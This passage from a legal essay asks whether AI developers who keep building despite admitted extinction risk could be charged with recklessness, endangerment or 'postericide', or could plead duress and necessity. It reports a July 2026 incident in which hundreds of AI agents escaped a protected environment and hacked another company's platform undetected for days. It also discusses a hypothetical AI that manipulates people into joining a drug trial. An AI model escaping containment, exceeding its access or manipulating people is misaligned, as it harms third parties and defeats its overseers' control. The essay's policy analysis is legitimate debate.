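The AI company head's estimate of one in twenty is near the bottom of this range. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the field, has said 10 to 20 per cent, but he thinks any such number is a wild guess. A guess can still matter in court, because recklessness depends on what the defendant knew or believed about the risk. By saying "one in twenty", the head of the company has given the prosecution part of its case. A rival who says nothing, or who sincerely thinks the danger is tiny, is harder to convict. If prosecutors began to use such statements, executives would probably stop making them, and the public would lose a warning from people who see the systems before anyone else.

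### Why they keep building

Nolan reports that Samuel Marks, another Anthropic researcher, said companies keep building because of commercial pressure and because they fear "less responsible" competitors. This is the race argument, that a developer must keep building because rivals will build anyway. Musk put it more bluntly in June 2025. He said he had held back for years, then realised that "it's happening whether I do it or not" and decided he would rather take part than watch. He added that even if it turned out badly, he would at least like to be alive to see it.

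Amodei has written a much fuller defence. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), he argued that refusing to build AI either deprives people of its benefits or leaves it to authoritarian powers, but that building it too fast is reckless. He went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), calling a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". He thinks authoritarian states must not win the race, that the benefits of AI are great, and that it is possible to build it safely. He writes that if his company no longer believed AI could be built safely, it would stop.

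He also objects to comparing AI development to rolling dice, because the odds depend on how carefully people build. In his view, a careful company can make everyone's systems safer by showing that good practices benefit a company, which he calls a "race to the top". He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices won them over, and says those companies then take more interest in the practices.

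Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, said in February 2026 that governments that let AI companies "play Russian roulette with every human being on earth" are failing in their duty (AFP, *AI 'arms race' risks human extinction, warns top computing expert*). But he believes that each of the companies' executives wants to disarm and can't do it alone, because investors would fire anyone who tried. That sounds rather like duress, although the threat is only dismissal.

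The race does leave some room to slow down. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has left it, but each has shown that it can lose some time and survive. On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had put off training its next model (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). The delay is at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment, and no incident prompted it (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). Amodei calls this very substantial when the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. OpenAI also says that it paused training its most capable models after Florida asked a judge in September to stop it developing new ones without outside oversight, according to a Reuters report cited in Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic,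 Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026).

### Charges before anyone dies

Many American states have a general crime of reckless endangerment. The Model Penal Code's version covers anyone who recklessly does something that places or may place another person in danger of death or serious injury. Its literal wording fits the head of the AI company well.

A prosecutor would still struggle, because courts are used to punishing dangers that have killed people before, such as firing a gun towards a house, and are reluctant to speculate about new ones. The best comparison may be with careless work on something that people's lives depend on. Engineers generally design a bridge so that the chance of serious structural failure over fifty years is below one in 100,000, according to *If Anyone Builds It*. A one-in-twenty risk is 5,000 times that. But the developer has no long experience to base the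 estimate on, as bridge engineers do, only judgement about a machine that doesn't exist yet.

If today's models are low-risk, as Hubinger says, the prosecutor also has to name the act that endangers people, which might be the decision to train a much stronger model or to release it. A charge brought early looks speculative, but waiting may mean bringing it after the damage is done.

A public nuisance also doesn't require a death. It is an unreasonable interference with a public right, such as the right to safe roads or clean water, and it can be a crime or a ground for a civil claim. On 12 November 2026 four nonprofit groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business in San Francisco, asking a judge to freeze development of the most advanced models. According to Bot Mutiny, they rely on California's law against unfair business practices and also argue public nuisance. No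 court had ruled by the following day. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) draws much of its case from the executives' own warnings.

Duress would not help the companies in that suit, because it excuses a person for what he has already done, and the judge has to decide what the companies may do next. They could still use the race argument to claim that an order against five American companies would harm the public by handing the lead to somebody worse.

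Other people want new laws instead. David Krueger, a computer scientist who helped to set up Britain's AI Safety Institute, thinks extinction is "more likely than not" unless governments change course. He wants international limits on what AI systems can do, enforced mostly by governments, according to Mattila's *Preventing Apocalypse or a Political Power Grab?*. In the United States, Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed banning superintelligence. His bill would set a maximum of 20 years in prison for breaking or evading the ban, whether or not anyone is hurt, according to his office's *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act Release Summary*. In early September the full text was unpublished and the bill's support was unclear, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026).

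If Congress debated the race and still imposed a ban of that kind, it would come close to ruling out the Model Penal Code's version of necessity.

### Postericide

McKinnon (2017), in *Endangering Humanity*, proposes an international crime called *postericide*, defined as "intentional or reckless conduct fit to bring about the near extinction of humanity". She compares it to drunk driving. A prosecutor has to prove that the driver was over the limit, but not that the journey was likely to kill anyone, because the evidence shows that driving in that state causes deaths. The equivalent for postericide is creating or worsening an "extinction mechanism", a process that, if it continued, could kill everyone or quickly reduce the population towards nothing. McKinnon expects that usually only states and large companies could do this, but courts would convict individuals for their part in it, as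 they do in nearly all international trials.

The comparison also shows that the danger from AI is harder to prove, because we know what alcohol does to drivers from many crashes and have no similar record of AI disasters. McKinnon adopts the philosopher Henry Shue's test for when we may ignore exact probabilities. The possible loss must be massive, prevention must not cost too much, and we must understand how the disaster would happen and see the conditions for it building up. A defence lawyer would point out that McKinnon herself puts AI among the dangers for which we have far less evidence and theory than we have for climate change.

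The prosecution might answer with an incident from July 2026 that several of the companies' critics cite. According to Irreplaceable Education Fund, hundreds of OpenAI's agents escaped from a supposedly protected environment and hacked another company's platform, and OpenAI took days to notice. Amodei accepts that nobody was hurt and that the economic damage was minimal, but thinks that more capable agents with similar faults could have caused a catastrophe. The incident is evidence of how control might be lost, but it takes several more steps to get from loss of control to extinction.

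A developer would use the race argument to deny that he was reckless. For McKinnon, a reckless person knows that the danger he imposes is impermissible and takes no proper account of the reasons against imposing it. A developer who thinks his work lowers the total risk would deny that the danger is impermissible. McKinnon also acknowledges that international criminal law has no precedent for a crime of endangerment. *International Criminal Law and the Future of Humanity* proposes a narrower crime, "omnicide", which would cover only the intentional destruction of humanity. The head of the AI company could not be guilty of omnicide, because he hopes that nobody will die.

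### Paying for near misses

The law could make developers pay for the danger they create instead of punishing them. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, law professor Weil points out that courts in negligence cases ask whether a driver was speeding or drunk, but hardly ever whether the journey was worth making. A developer who runs all the standard safety tests would therefore probably escape liability, even if building the system was a bad idea. Weil wants courts to treat advanced AI like dynamite or a pet tiger and make its owner pay for the harm it does, however careful the owner was.

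Suing for damages doesn't work for the worst disasters. Nobody can sue after extinction, and a company that killed a million people would go bankrupt long before it had paid for them. According to Irreplaceable Education Fund, Anthropic warns in its own share prospectus that the whole insurance industry may be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. Weil proposes making companies pay extra after a near miss. In his example, an AI system running a drug trial can't find enough volunteers honestly, so it manipulates people into joining, and some of them suffer terrible side effects. The court would award those people ordinary damages, plus punitive damages for the much larger disaster that a similar system might have caused.

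The total a developer can be made to pay depends on how common near misses are. Suppose that a company and its insurers can pay at most $100 billion per incident. If there are a thousand near misses for every catastrophe, the payments can add up to $100 trillion. If there are only ten, they can reach $1 trillion. At $10 million a life, killing eight billion people does $80,000 trillion of harm, which is 800 times the most that a thousand near misses could cover. Weil accepts that his scheme fails if near misses are rare, and that lawmakers might then need to require approval before release. In *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, he also concedes that companies might learn to prevent small failures without doing much to prevent a catastrophe.

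Still, the scheme can deal with the race argument, because a developer could be right to race and still owe money to the people it endangered. American law already treats shipowners this way. A shipowner who ties up at a stranger's dock to save his vessel from a storm may do nothing wrong, but he must pay for the damage to the dock. Amodei supports existing liability, but in the form that depends on fault. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a passage that would hold companies responsible where they fail to take reasonable care. Under that rule, a company could argue in its defence that its rivals' speed affected how much care was reasonable.

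### No court afterwards

All these proceedings have to take place before an extinction, but the bar mainly applies once somebody has committed murder. It also covers attempted murder, though that requires an intention to kill, which a merely reckless developer doesn't have. As it stands, then, the bar can never apply to an actual extinction, because no court would be left to apply it. It could apply only to a disaster that killed some people but left others alive, and only in places, such as California, where a reckless killing can be murder.

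The bar would cover extinction risk only if legislators extended it to an endangerment offence. Whether they should depends on how well the judges' reasons for the bar apply to extinction risk.

A developer's plea of duress would normally fail before a court considered the bar on killing. A rival's dangerous system does threaten the developer with death, along with everybody else, but the danger isn't immediate, the developer can ask governments for help, and it joined the race voluntarily. The discussion below assumes, for the sake of argument, that a court found all the conditions met anyway.

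### Ranking lives

The judges in 1884 asked how anyone could compare the value of lives, and were troubled that the sailors had chosen the weakest person in the boat. The developer doesn't choose a victim, and its own staff and shareholders are in as much danger as everyone else, so this reason for the bar mostly doesn't apply.

The developer does make another comparison on other people's behalf. When Amodei says that authoritarian states must not build AI first, he weighs a chance that everyone dies against a chance that many people live under worse governments. Compton made a similar comparison about the Nazis and came to the opposite conclusion. A farmer in China runs the same risk as a programmer in California, partly so that the farmer's own government loses. He might agree to that if asked. The developer has decided for the farmer what his life is worth risking for, though without saying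 that his life is worth less than the programmer's.

### Who says it is necessary?

The objection that the person who profits shouldn't judge the necessity applies almost unchanged to AI developers. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, observes that when Amodei called for a slowdown, his company was winning the race, preparing to sell shares to the public and describing a market worth $30 trillion. Amodei promises to stop if the company no longer believes it can build AI safely, but the company itself would make that judgment.

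Amodei can reply that he has invited other people to check. Anthropic has begun working with outside evaluators, who will have much the same access as employees, and he wants the law to require the same of every leading company. That is much more than Dudley or Compton offered, and a court should give him credit for it. But on his description, the evaluators verify safety practices, report incidents and help to assess the models. They don't decide whether the race makes the work necessary, and he doesn't say that they could stop the work.

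The developer could also point to his staff's candour. Hubinger and Marks said publicly that their employer's products might kill everyone, which did little to help the company, although Axios reports that some critics regard such warnings as hype. But people can be honest without being impartial. Dudley and Stephens, for example, told everyone at Falmouth what they had done.

### Chance and certainty

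Apart from his main reasons, Lord Coleridge remarked that the sailors had taken a life for certain in return for only a chance of saving their own. The AI company is in the opposite position, because the deaths are uncertain, while continuing to build makes it fairly sure of keeping its place in the market.

The developer's best point is that, if the risk of extinction is one in twenty, it will probably kill nobody, and it does not want anyone to die. That is a good reason to convict it of something less than murder, but a weaker reason to acquit it, because the benefit that is supposed to excuse the risk, stopping a worse system, is also uncertain.

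Lord Coleridge also noted that killing Parker would have been pointless if a ship had come the next day. For a developer, the equivalent of that ship would be a rival willing to stop. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has said he would support a pause if he knew that other companies and countries were pausing too, and Amodei has said he favours trying to slow down if other countries do, according to the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*. Unlike the sailors, who could only wait for a ship, the two men can contact each other.

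The developer would answer that competition law makes such agreements risky without government support, and that a deal between American companies doesn't bind China. Both points are fair, and they suggest that a developer should have to show it tried to stop the race. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) says he would pause research as soon as possible and try very hard to negotiate with China. He would resume only if that failed and China seemed determined to race whatever happened, and then as slowly as he could without losing. A developer that had tried this and failed could plead necessity much more convincingly than one that had assumed from the start that nobody else would stop.

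### How much heroism?

English law required the men on the *Mignonette* to starve rather than kill, so it would be odd if it did not also require a chief executive to defy his investors. Russell may be right that they would fire him, but Coxon gave up his job voluntarily. A person of reasonable firmness would refuse if he stood to lose only money or position.

The obvious reply is that the developer stands to lose more than money. If he sincerely believes that a careless rival will otherwise kill everyone, including his own children, he is more like the mother whose children will die if she defies the gunman. Lord Hailsham's praise of heroes was least convincing in cases like hers. The developer's commercial motives don't refute this, since he can want both to get rich and to keep his children alive.

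But this reply changes the plea from pressure that no one could bear to a justification, that refusing would have made things worse. The developer then has to show that his joining the race lowers the total risk, and Musk's preference for taking part over watching would do little to show that.

### Encouraging the next company

The Lords in *Howe* feared that gang leaders would protect their followers from conviction by threatening them. Competing AI companies can give one another the same protection without planning to, because each can plead the pressure created by the others' work. If that pressure is an excuse, every company that joins the race strengthens the defence of all the others.

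The bar is also more likely to change behaviour here than it was in *Howe*, because a company has lawyers and several months to consult them. Mowshowitz argues that Anthropic's racing leads others to race too, and he thinks its safety standards are still far too low to make that worthwhile.

Amodei would say that good examples spread too, and that punishing the most careful company would remove the one that gets the others to improve. He admits a tension, because a company has most influence when it leads, and leading speeds everyone up. He also admits that the approach works to some extent for a company that is behind, which weakens the claim that a careful company has to lead.

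Another reply is that an American law wouldn't deter a developer in Beijing, so the bar might stop only the companies that obey laws. This is a serious objection to one country acting alone, and it gives countries a reason to adopt the bar together. But if each country excused its own companies because of the others, nobody would have any reason to slow down.

### Mercy

Lord Coleridge and the Lords in *Howe* thought a harsh rule was acceptable because officials would show mercy to people who deserved it. An endangerment offence would rely less on such mercy because it would not have to carry a mandatory life sentence. A judge could take the race into account in sentencing, as the tribunal did with the threats against Erdemović. A developer who had done the right thing could still object to being convicted at all, but that would be a much less serious complaint than one about a life sentence.

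The greater danger is that officials would be too merciful. A government that wants its own companies to win may never prosecute them, and Russell accused governments of failing in their duty. The developer could reply that this leniency is itself a democratic choice, and that elected politicians have a better right than judges to decide how much danger to accept to stay ahead. That is a reasonable reply to the programmer in California, who can vote against those politicians, but not to the farmer in China, who can't.
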